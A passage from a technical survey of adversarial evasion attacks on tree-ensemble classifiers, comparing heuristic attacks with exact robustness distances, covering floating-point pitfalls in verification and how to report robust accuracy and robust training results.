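The result depends on the starting point. From (12, 7), the attack moves straight to (9, 6), the nearest point in the same region, and stops there whichever distance it is minimizing. That point is optimal under L1, but now the attack misses the L2 and L-infinity optima. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the attack from 20 random starting points and keep the best result. To find each starting point, they add random noise to the input until the class changes, then search along the line back to the input for a closer point that still evades. After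 the attack stops, they make small random changes and continue if these lead to a closer evasion.

Replacing a leaf works better than moving one feature because it can change several features at once. In the step from (4, 12) to (6, 10), x1 rises by 2 and x2 falls by 2. A search that moves one feature at a time would be stuck at (4, 12), because lowering x2 alone restores the original class. Zhang and colleagues tested such a one-feature search under L2 on a model that classifies all ten digits. It reached an average distance of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for leaf replacement without the random changes. A search that tried every leaf of every tree reached 0.081 but took over 20 times as long as leaf replacement.

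When the attack stops, no single replacement gives a closer evasion. Zhang and colleagues prove a somewhat stronger result, that no combination of the replacements that would each bring the point closer but restore the original class gives a closer evasion either. The replacements' effects on the score add up, so if several together kept the class flipped, the least harmful of them would also keep it flipped on its own, and the attack would have made that replacement instead of stopping. The proof doesn't cover combinations in which one replacement first moves the point farther away, like the one needed under L1 in the example.

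### Training points and random changes

RBA-Appr, introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2019, uses the training data to find a close evasion. For each training example of the other class, it finds the region of points that reach the same leaves as the example, then computes the point in that region nearest to the input. If the running example had a positive training example at (8, 13), the method would find (6, 10), which reaches the same leaves. But with hundreds of trees, the region around a training example can be very small, so the evasion may be little closer than the example itself.

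Cube, an attack Andriushchenko and Hein published in 2019, needs only the model's scores. It moves a few randomly chosen features to the edge of an L-infinity ball and keeps the change if the score moves towards the other class. With radius 4 in the running example, raising x1 to 8 lifts the sum from −4 to −1, and then raising x2 to 10 lifts it to +2. Square Attack, originally designed for images, also makes random changes and keeps those that make the model's prediction worse.

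Attacks that try only the ends of each feature's allowed range can miss an evasion in between. For instance, a feature might flip the class between thresholds 5 and 6 and restore it above 6. Zaro addressed this in November 2026 with a search that reads the thresholds from the model. For each feature in turn, it tries both ends of the range and values just below and above the thresholds within reach, then keeps the value with the lowest attack score. It tries at most 24 thresholds per feature and goes through all the features three times. If 24 or fewer thresholds are within reach, it finds the best value for that feature with the others held fixed. Because it changes one feature at a time, it can still miss an evasion that requires changing two together.

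### Attacks that see only the predicted class

SignOPT and HopSkipJump (HSJA) are designed for an outsider who can see only a model's decisions, such as whether a spam filter blocked a message. They start from an evasion and search for the boundary between the two classes. They then test many nearby points to estimate which direction along the boundary leads closer to the original input. Each such step takes between 100 and about 630 queries in the versions that Zhang and colleagues tested.

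The boundary of a tree ensemble is hard to follow because it is a staircase. In the running example, it runs from (4, 12) along x2 = 12 to (6, 12), then down to (6, 10). Under L2, the corner at (6, 12) is 6.32 from the input, farther than the starting distance of 6. An attack that accepts only improvements therefore can't get past the corner to (6, 10), at distance 4.47, which the leaf-tuple attack reaches in one step.

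*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, September 2025) presents a more recent label-only attack for tabular data. The attack ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It changes influential features more often and by increasing amounts until the class flips, then searches between the last point with the original class and the first evasion. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values one at a time, as long as the class stays flipped. After each change, it adjusts the values to satisfy rules such as whole numbers and valid categories.

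Moving features back one at a time can also miss the optimum. If the last stage started at (9, 12) in the running example, returning x2 to 6 would give (9, 6), while returning x1 to 4 would give (4, 12). Either way, the other feature could not then move any closer to its original value, so the attack would miss (6, 10).

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates consistently above 90% across models that include tree ensembles. A high success rate indicates fragility only if the allowed change is small, since a large enough change can usually flip any model's prediction. Their attack minimises a distance that gives more weight to changes in influential features, so its results are not directly comparable with r* under L1 or L2.

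### Smoothing the trees or attacking a substitute

Instead of avoiding gradients, one can approximate the trees by a smooth function that has them. Lucic and colleagues explored this for counterfactual explanations in 2022. A common approach replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition, for example the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

for the branch above threshold t. The constant k sets how steep the transition is. An input then reaches every leaf to some degree, and the output changes smoothly with each feature.

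With k = 1, the smoothed version of the running example has a slope of about 0.33 in x1 and 0.06 in x2 at (4, 6), so a gradient method would mostly raise x1. But the approximation is poor. At (6, 10) the smoothed sum is about −0.7, a negative prediction, while the real ensemble gives +2. A steeper transition matches the trees more closely, but the gradient is again nearly zero at many points. With k = 10, both slopes at (4, 6) are below one ten-millionth. An evasion of the smoothed model therefore needs checking on the real trees, and even one that passes may be much farther from the original input than necessary.

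In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a neural network for the same task as a substitute model, finds evasions of the network with a gradient method and tries them on the trees. Hybrid attacks, described in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, then improve these evasions by querying the real model.

Transfer attacks may reveal little about the real model's robustness. In Zaro's experiments, attacks computed on a substitute network left the detection rates of both tree ensembles at 99.9% or higher, even with the largest changes allowed. The exact search later showed that the ensembles were robust to such changes. But the transferred attacks were also weak against a convolutional network that was not robust. They reduced its detection rate to 76%, while a gradient attack on the network itself reduced it to 22%.

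### How close the attacks come to the exact distance

Zhang and colleagues compared the distances found by five attacks with the exact distances from the 2016 program. The table shows their results for ordinary boosted trees under L-infinity. Each figure is an attack's average distance divided by the average r*, so a perfect attack would score 1.

| Dataset | Leaf tuple | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT | Training points |
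|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 1.00 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 25 |
| Diabetes | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.06 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| ijcnn1 | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Covtype | 1.14 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Webspam | 1.25 | 3.8 | 29 | 16 | 64 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1.49 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 15 |
| All ten digits | 2.07 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 14 | 70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.15 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 12 | 47 |

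Of the heuristics, the leaf-tuple attack found the closest evasions on every dataset and took at most 0.37 seconds per input, while the exact program needed minutes on the larger models. Its distances were within about 6% of r* on four datasets but about twice r* on the ten digits and Fashion-MNIST. Label-only attacks did reasonably well on small models and very badly on Webspam and the images. Searching among training points was nearly as good as the leaf-tuple attack on breast-cancer data, where the model has four trees. On the ten digits, that search found an average distance of 0.983 on a scale from 0 to 1, so at least one pixel typically changed from almost black to almost white or the reverse.

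Some of these ratios are imprecise. The HIGGS distances were rounded to 0.004, which could hide a difference of 10% or more, and the exact averages for the four slowest datasets cover only 50 inputs. The L1 results avoid the sampling problem because every method ran on the same 50 inputs. In those results, the leaf-tuple attack's ratio was 1.65 on the ten digits and 1.44 on Fashion-MNIST. The error on images is therefore real, but its size depends on the distance measure and the sample.

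Images are probably harder because the attack has to change more leaves to reach the optimum. On the ten digits, the attack's final point typically differed from the optimal one in 33 of 400 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, on half the inputs, the attack could have reached the optimal point from there by replacing about seven leaves at a time. On the diabetes data, the attack typically ended with the optimal leaves.

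The attack did better on random forests, where its average distance was at most 7% above r* under L2 and 17% above under L-infinity. On robustly trained boosted models, its average distance was 1% to 43% above r* under L-infinity. But under L1, its distance for the robust ten-digit model was 2.33 times r*, so robust training does not make the attack reliable in general.

On the ordinary ten-digit model, the clique method gave a lower bound of 0.011 on the average r*, and the leaf-tuple attack gave an upper bound of 0.029. Together they took under ten seconds per input. The exact average was 0.014, so most of the gap came from the attack's upper bound. Without the exact value, a tester could not have known which bound was loose.

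### How a weak attack makes a fragile model look robust

SignOPT's distances would make the ordinary ten-digit model appear to withstand changes 14 times as large as it can. This overestimate can also distort comparisons between models, because an attack may be much weaker on one model than on another. The table gives average L-infinity distances for two models that classify all ten digits.

| Method | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model | Apparent improvement |
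|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |
| Leaf tuple | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5 times |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3 times |
| SignOPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 3 times |

All the attacks rank the models correctly, but the weaker ones greatly understate the benefit of robust training because they overestimate the distance more for the ordinary model than for robustly trained ones. The averages come from different numbers of inputs, so the factors are approximate.

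Sometimes a weak attack reverses the ranking. In July 2026, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* compared XGBoost models and random forests on four cybersecurity datasets. One of its attacks, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the model's output changes. On trees, this estimate is usually zero, like the gradient itself. The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over radii from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

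| Dataset | XGBoost, ZOO | XGBoost, Square Attack | Forest, ZOO | Forest, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 98% | 36% | 92% | 79% |
| NF-ToN-IoT (network traffic) | 97% | 46% | 68% | 48% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 100% | 44% | 65% | 49% |

On these datasets, XGBoost looks more robust than the forest under ZOO and less robust under Square Attack, though only slightly less on NF-ToN-IoT. On the fourth dataset, UNSW-NB15, XGBoost's accuracy was 89% under ZOO and 30% under Square Attack. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave similar gaps between the two attacks on all four datasets.

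ZOO did not fail for lack of queries. On the phishing data, it used 980 queries per input at each radius, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Running it for ten times as many steps did not lower XGBoost's accuracy. The running example shows why random search succeeds. Moving both features of (4, 6) by 4 in random directions gives one of four points, and one of these, (8, 10), is an evasion.

The study attributes ZOO's partial success against forests to their smoother boundaries. But a forest's output is also constant within each cell, so smaller cells are a likelier reason. The phishing forest had trees up to 12 levels deep, twice as deep as the XGBoost model's, so it could have many more thresholds for a small change to cross.

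HopSkipJump, which does not need scores, reduced XGBoost's average accuracy on the phishing data to 65%, far lower than under ZOO but much higher than under Square Attack. The study ran HopSkipJump on fewer inputs and with a small query budget, so it may understate what the attack can do. All these accuracies are for attacks that did not have to produce valid inputs. Because many of the phishing features take only two or three values, some of the evasions may be impossible in practice.

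A weak attack can also make a real improvement look like a loss. When the researchers retrained the phishing XGBoost model on evasions, its average accuracy rose from 37% to 76% under Square Attack but fell from 98% to 93% under ZOO, the weaker attack.

Trees are sometimes proposed as a defence because they lack a useful gradient. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) adds XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosted-tree library, to a group of intrusion detectors, partly because gradient attacks on them are largely uninformative. This reasoning holds for gradient attacks, but random search still exposed the weakness of the phishing XGBoost model, which also lacked a useful gradient.

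A failed attack sometimes reflects a robust model. Zaro's threshold-reading search left detection at 99.7% for both the forest and XGBoost, and the exact search described earlier confirmed that evasions were rare. Without the exact result, the 99.7% could equally have come from a search that missed most evasions.

Running several attacks reduces this risk, provided that the weak ones do not dilute the result. AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues, calculates a standard score from all its attacks and a worst-case score from only the most effective ones, so the standard score can look better because some attacks are poor. For distances, a tester can keep the smallest value found for each input, since every attack gives an upper bound on the same r*. The average of these minimum values is never higher than the best single attack's average on the same inputs, and it is lower whenever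 different attacks find the smallest distance on different inputs.

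## Checking the answer and reporting robustness

An exact solver avoids the errors of a weak attack, but its proof applies to the mathematical program, and the deployed model may round numbers or treat ties differently. The answer can then be wrong for the deployed model, because a tree's output jumps at each threshold and a difference in the eighth digit of one feature can change the prediction.

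### Rounding at the thresholds

The running example follows XGBoost's convention for a value equal to a threshold, so (9, 6) is an evasion of the input (4, 6). Scikit-learn puts such a value on the other side of the split, as *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* describes. In a scikit-learn forest with the same trees, x1 = 9 would count as below 9, so Tree A would still give −2, the sum would be −1, and the class would stay negative. Khouna and colleagues therefore change which end each interval includes when the model comes from XGBoost.

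Libraries also store numbers at different precisions. Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, while single precision uses 32 bits and keeps about seven. XGBoost converts both features and thresholds to single precision. Scikit-learn rounds the features to single precision but keeps the thresholds in double, according to *Float, double with ONNX* (2019). *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies* describes LightGBM's thresholds as double precision, but tidypredict's *Float precision at split boundaries* describes them as single, so a tester should check the installed version.

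A tutorial in the XGBoost documentation shows how rounding can change a prediction. Its model has one tree, which compares a date, written as a number, with the threshold 20180132. The date 20180131 is below the threshold, but single precision cannot represent it exactly and rounds it up to 20180132. The model therefore sends the date to the upper branch, while a program using double precision would send it to the lower one.

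The trees exported in the same tutorial also leave out the model's base score, a constant, and this can cause a larger error. The exported file lists leaf values of 0.514 and −0.327, but the model's actual scores are −0.179 and −1.020. Both are lower by 0.693, which matches the base score. The real model gives every input a negative score, so it has no evasions, but a program built from the exported leaf values alone would find one.

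Rounding matters most when a feature has to drop below a threshold. Suppose the input to the running example is (12, 6), which the ensemble classifies as positive. The nearest evasion has x1 just below 9. A solver might return 8.9999999, but in single precision this rounds to 9, and the class stays positive.

The guard value of 0.0001 that Kantchelian and colleagues use would give 8.9999. They chose it to match the order of magnitude of the solver's numerical tolerance, but it is too large for some models. On the ordinary Webspam model from 2019, the average r* was 0.00076, so the guard would be 13% of that distance. The step also lands in the wrong cell if another threshold lies less than 0.0001 away. A safer choice is the largest single-precision number below the threshold, which is about 8.999999 here.

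The deployed model may also be a converted copy. ONNX is a common format for moving trained models between systems, and many of its converters use single precision. According to ONNX's *Issues when switching to float*, the lower precision usually does little harm if the prediction function is continuous. A tree's prediction can jump at a threshold, so the copy and the original can disagree on inputs near one. The tester should therefore check the answer on the deployed copy.

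### Scores close to zero

A solver allows small violations of its constraints. By default, Gurobi accepts a binary variable as an integer if it is within 0.00001 of 0 or 1, and allows constraint violations of up to 0.000001. In the running example, setting p2 to 0.00001 instead of 0 changes Tree A's output by 0.00003. With 1,000 trees like it, the error could reach 0.03 in the worst case, enough for a small negative sum to be counted as a flip.

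Khouna and colleagues tightened these settings for their 2026 comparison:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Gurobi's tolerance for constraints | 10⁻⁹ |
| Gurobi's tolerance for whole numbers | 10⁻⁹ |
| Gurobi's IntegralityFocus option, which makes it try harder to return whole numbers | 1 |
| Margin by which the target class must win | 10⁻⁷, reduced from 10⁻⁴ in OCEAN |
| Scores in their own method, CPCF | multiplied by 10⁹ and rounded to whole numbers |

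Rounding changes each score by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a boosted model with 100 trees, the errors add up to at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the margin. With 500 trees they could reach 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the margin, although positive and negative errors will mostly cancel.

Too large a margin excludes real evasions, but one that is too small may admit points that do not flip the deployed model's prediction, because the library makes its own rounding errors when it adds up the trees' outputs.

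Rounding errors depend on the precision and order of the calculation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on neural networks, gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision and 0 in single. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness proofs for a neural network. For trees, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) recommends using the library's own precision and formula. The formula matters because adding up a forest's outputs and then dividing by the number of trees can give a different last digit from dividing each output first.

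If copying the library's arithmetic is impractical, the tester can solve the program twice, with different thresholds on the sum. Let m be larger than the combined rounding error of the library and the solver. Requiring a sum of at least −m keeps every real evasion, so the resulting minimum distance is a lower bound on the true one. Requiring at least +m gives a point that also flips the real model. If the two distances agree, rounding of the scores has not affected the result.

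### Checks on the program and its answers

Before solving anything, it is worth checking that the mixed-integer program reproduces the model's scores. For a few hundred inputs, including some that lie exactly on thresholds, the tester sets the threshold variables to match the input and adds up the selected leaf values. Each total should match the library's raw score. This catches a missing base score or the wrong convention for ties.

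After solving, the tester runs the deployed model on the returned point, using the deployed system's number format. If the class does not change, the tester compares the leaves the point reaches with those the solver selected to find the tree where they differ. A mismatch usually means that a feature is on the wrong side of a threshold, and moving it by one representable number may fix this. If all the leaves match, the score is probably too close to zero. The tester can then exclude the cell containing the point, using the constraint described earlier for cells without valid inputs, and solve again.

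The distance also needs to be recomputed from the original input and the returned point. This catches coefficients assigned to the wrong interval, features left on the wrong scale, and L2 distances that are still squared.

None of these checks would detect a closer evasion that the program wrongly excludes. To detect one, the tester needs to compare the program's answer with exhaustive enumeration on a small model. The running example can be the first test, since a correct implementation must return a distance of 1 under L0, 5 under L1, 4.47 under L2 and 4 under L-infinity. The tester should then try a few random ensembles with two or three features, including cases where some feature values must decrease to flip the prediction.

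Enumeration can go further than this when there are few features. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* presents VoTE, a tool that lists every input region with a constant output. For a forest of 20 trees with six features and depths up to 10, VoTE checked 3,000 test inputs at a radius of 0.05 in 56 seconds on a desktop computer.

On large models, other methods can partially check the solver's optimum. No attack should find a valid evasion closer than the optimum, and no lower bound should exceed it. Any violation means one of the programs has an error.

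### What each result permits one to claim

The table assumes that any evasion has passed the checks above. The examples use the input (4, 6) under L1, where r* is 5.

| Result | Permitted claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solver proves optimality | r* equals this distance, within the solver's tolerances | r* = 5 |
| Time limit, with an incumbent and a lower bound | r* lies between the two | 3.33 to 5 |
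| Time limit, with a lower bound but no incumbent | r* is at least the bound | at least 3 |
| Evasion from a heuristic only | r* is at most its distance | at most 6, from (4, 12) |
| Heuristic finds no evasion | Nothing about r* | none |
| Lower bound only | r* is at least the bound | at least 2, from the nearest threshold |
| Solver proves there is no solution | No permitted change flips the class | neither feature may increase |

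Solvers also use a tolerance when they declare a solution optimal. By default, Gurobi stops when the incumbent is within 0.01% of the lower bound. This rarely matters when measuring robustness, but it can explain why two exact solvers give answers that differ in the fifth digit.

### Unsolved inputs

Robust accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have no evasion within ε. If the solver runs out of time on some inputs, the result is a range. Treating the unsolved inputs as evadable gives the lower end, and treating them as robust gives the upper end. Chen and colleagues call the lower end, which is the share with a proof, "verified accuracy".

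The following numbers are invented. Two models each face the same 1,000 test inputs.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 60 | 80 |
| Evasion found | 200 | 250 |
| Proved to have no evasion | 590 | 650 |
| Unsolved | 150 | 20 |
| Robust accuracy | 59% to 74% | 65% to 67% |
| Figure if unsolved inputs are dropped | 69.4% | 66.3% |

Dropping the unsolved inputs makes P look better than Q, but the ranges overlap, so either model could be more robust. P's figure of 69.4% is about ten percentage points too high if all 150 of its unsolved inputs have evasions, and almost five points too low if none do.

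Unsolved inputs are rarely a random sample. Robust inputs may time out more often because they need a complete proof, and dropping them would make the model look more fragile than it is. This can also bias comparisons between models, because a more robust model may have more inputs dropped.

The bias is even clearer for average distances. Suppose three inputs have r* values of 2, 3 and 4, and the solver stops on a fourth with a lower bound of 5 and an incumbent of 9. The average r* is between 3.5 and 4.5, but dropping the fourth input gives 3, which is below that range. The median is exactly 3.5, because the fourth value is the largest wherever it lies in its range. Khouna and colleagues treat running times similarly when they vary the size of the models, counting every unsolved search as taking the full 900-second limit before they take the median.

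Reported results can also omit whole methods. Gerlach and colleagues allowed each method 48 hours per dataset and left out the methods that could not finish on the three largest. The missing entries in their results are therefore due to running time rather than poor robustness.

This range does not include sampling error. For a robust accuracy near 70%, the usual 95% margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 inputs and 13 points with 50.

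A report should state the distance measure, the scale of the features, the constraints on valid inputs, the time limit and the number of unsolved inputs. It should also state how the tester chose the inputs, because an average over correctly classified inputs will be higher than one that counts each misclassified input as zero.

### The 2016 comparison of seven models

Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade, in a comparison that combined exact distances with upper bounds. They used Gurobi to compute exact distances for the boosted trees, the random forest, two linear models and a model that takes the maximum over groups of linear classifiers. For the neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, they had only upper bounds from attacks.

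The exact results alone show that the two linear models were harder to evade than either tree ensemble under all four distances, even though they misclassified 1.5% of the test images, at least six times as many as either ensemble. The model built from groups of linear classifiers was as accurate as the forest and more robust.

The comparison with the neural network and the support vector machine is less certain, because their true r* may be lower than the values the attacks found. The support vector machine appeared the most robust of the seven, but that ranking is unproven. All the measurements used 100 images that every model classified correctly, and the researchers tuned the models on the test set. Neither choice obviously favours one type of model, but both limit how far the numbers apply to new data.

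### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their digit model with a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they used their fast L0 heuristic to alter all 11,876 training images. It could change up to 28 pixels per image, by any amount, to push the score as far as possible towards the wrong class. They then trained the next tree on both the original and altered images, all with their correct labels.

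The hardened model misclassified 0.20% of the test images, compared with 0.25% for the original. It appeared harder to evade under L0 but was easier to evade under the other three distances.

A simple calculation shows how both can happen at once. Suppose flipping one model takes a change of 0.5 in a single pixel, and flipping another takes changes of 0.01 in each of 20 pixels:

| Required change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
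|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 pixels by 0.01 each | 20 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.01 |

Training against large changes to a few pixels rewards a model for relying on many pixels but does not keep its thresholds far from typical pixel values. This is a plausible explanation for the 2016 result, though Kantchelian and colleagues did not test it. They also left open whether the method would work on other datasets.

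### Robust training and exact distances

Later methods build robustness into the choice of each split. For each candidate threshold, the training algorithm finds the training points that an attacker could push across it. The algorithm then scores the split by how well it would separate the classes if those points moved in the most damaging way.

Chen, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with six training points. The ordinary algorithm picks a threshold that classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can push two across it, which leaves four correct. The robust algorithm picks a threshold that misclassifies one point from the start, but no attacker can push any point across it, so the other five stay correct.

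In 2019, Chen and colleagues measured the effect for boosted trees using exact L-infinity distances, with features scaled to the range 0 to 1. Their robust models came from an earlier method of this kind.

| Dataset | Average r*, standard | Average r*, robustly trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits (MNIST) | 0.011 | 0.264 | 24 |
| Webspam | 0.00076 | 0.015 | 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.014 | 0.091 | 6.5 |
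| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.057 | 0.313 | 5.5 |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.0084 | 3.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.112 | 2.3 |
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.400 | 1.9 |
| Covtype | 0.028 | 0.046 | 1.6 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 1.2 |

On the ten digits, the standard model's average r* corresponds to about three of the 255 steps between black and white, and the robust model's to 67. The gain was far smaller on most of the non-image datasets. The ratios for the ten digits, Fashion-MNIST, HIGGS and Covtype are approximate because the samples were small.

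A larger r* may come with lower accuracy. Chen, Wang and colleagues report both r* and accuracy for their own training algorithm. The table compares ordinary training with theirs, again using exact L-infinity distances.

| Dataset | Boosted trees, accuracy | Boosted trees, r* | Forest, accuracy | Forest, r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.8% → 99.3% | 0.219 → 0.441 | 99.3% → 98.5% | 0.238 → 0.387 |
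| cod-rna (genetics) | 96.5% → 89.6% | 0.034 → 0.066 | 96.5% → 89.4% | 0.033 → 0.068 |
| ijcnn1 | 97.9% → 93.7% | 0.027 → 0.046 | 97.9% → 92.3% | 0.028 → 0.111 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 99.3% → 98.6% | 0.061 → 0.332 | 99.4% → 99.4% | 0.041 → 0.266 |

The robust forest for ijcnn1 has four times the r* of the ordinary one, but this is not a useful improvement. About 90.5% of the test inputs belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would be almost as accurate and would have no evasions. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their forest rarely predicts the other class.

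The average r* can also rise while r* falls for some inputs. On the breast-cancer data, robust training doubled the average r* of the boosted trees, but every input then had an evasion within 0.5, whereas the most robust input under ordinary training had an r* of 0.61. Sorting the exact distances shows such differences because it gives the robust accuracy at every radius.

### Recent results on robust training

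In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods, using the 2016 program to check each model at a fixed L-infinity radius. The table shows four of these methods. GROOT is a fast robust method for forests, and Robust Boost is a slower one for boosting. Each entry gives median accuracy, then median robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary forest | Ordinary boosting | GROOT forest | Robust Boost |
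|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 77%, 10% | 76%, 3% | 77%, 76% | 78%, 78% |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58%, 41% | 56%, 45% | 59%, 58% | 60%, 60% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 0.04 | 92%, 83% | 85%, 80% | 94%, 92% | 92%, 90% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 97%, 86% | 93%, 84% | 97%, 86% | 94%, 83% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73%, 70% | 69%, 66% | 70%, 69% | 73%, 72% |
| Adult (census) | 0.0033 | 85%, 84% | 81%, 81% | 85%, 84% | 85%, 85% |

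Robust training made a large difference on the fraud data but very little on the last three datasets, where the ordinary forest already withstood most changes of the chosen size. Training on the fraud data took 2.5 seconds with GROOT and 47 minutes with Robust Boost.

Gerlach and colleagues chose the radius for the fraud dataset so that about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions would flip, but in this table 87% do. They tuned the forests separately for the two steps, so the robustness of ordinary forests on this dataset seems to vary widely with their settings. A model that always predicted one class would also produce Robust Boost's identical figures of 78%, and accuracy alone can't rule out that Robust Boost is doing this.

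Adding random noise to the training data is a simpler approach with mixed results. In the 2019 study that introduced VoTE, adding 25 noisy copies of each training example raised the robust accuracy of one forest from 48.9% to 59.4% and lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. In the 2025 comparison, noise raised the robust accuracy of forests on Ionosphere from 83% to 88% but lowered it on German credit from 70% to 50%.

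Choosing among models that perform about equally well may help too. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examines sets of single decision trees that perform nearly as well as the best one. The sets average about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees, depending on the dataset. The researchers used the 2016 program to find evasions of the best tree and tested them on the others. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's were harder to fool. So an attack on one tree often fails on another, but the second tree may have equally close evasions of its own.

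The most recent result, in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026), measures robustness only with attacks. The researchers used Square Attack to create altered training examples equal to 25% of the original data, then retrained an XGBoost phishing detector on both. Accuracy on unaltered data fell by only 0.001, and average accuracy under Square Attack doubled, as described earlier. But the same attack was used for both training and testing, so the model may have become harder for that attack to fool without its r* increasing much. Computing r* for a few hundred inputs before and after retraining would show how much it increased.
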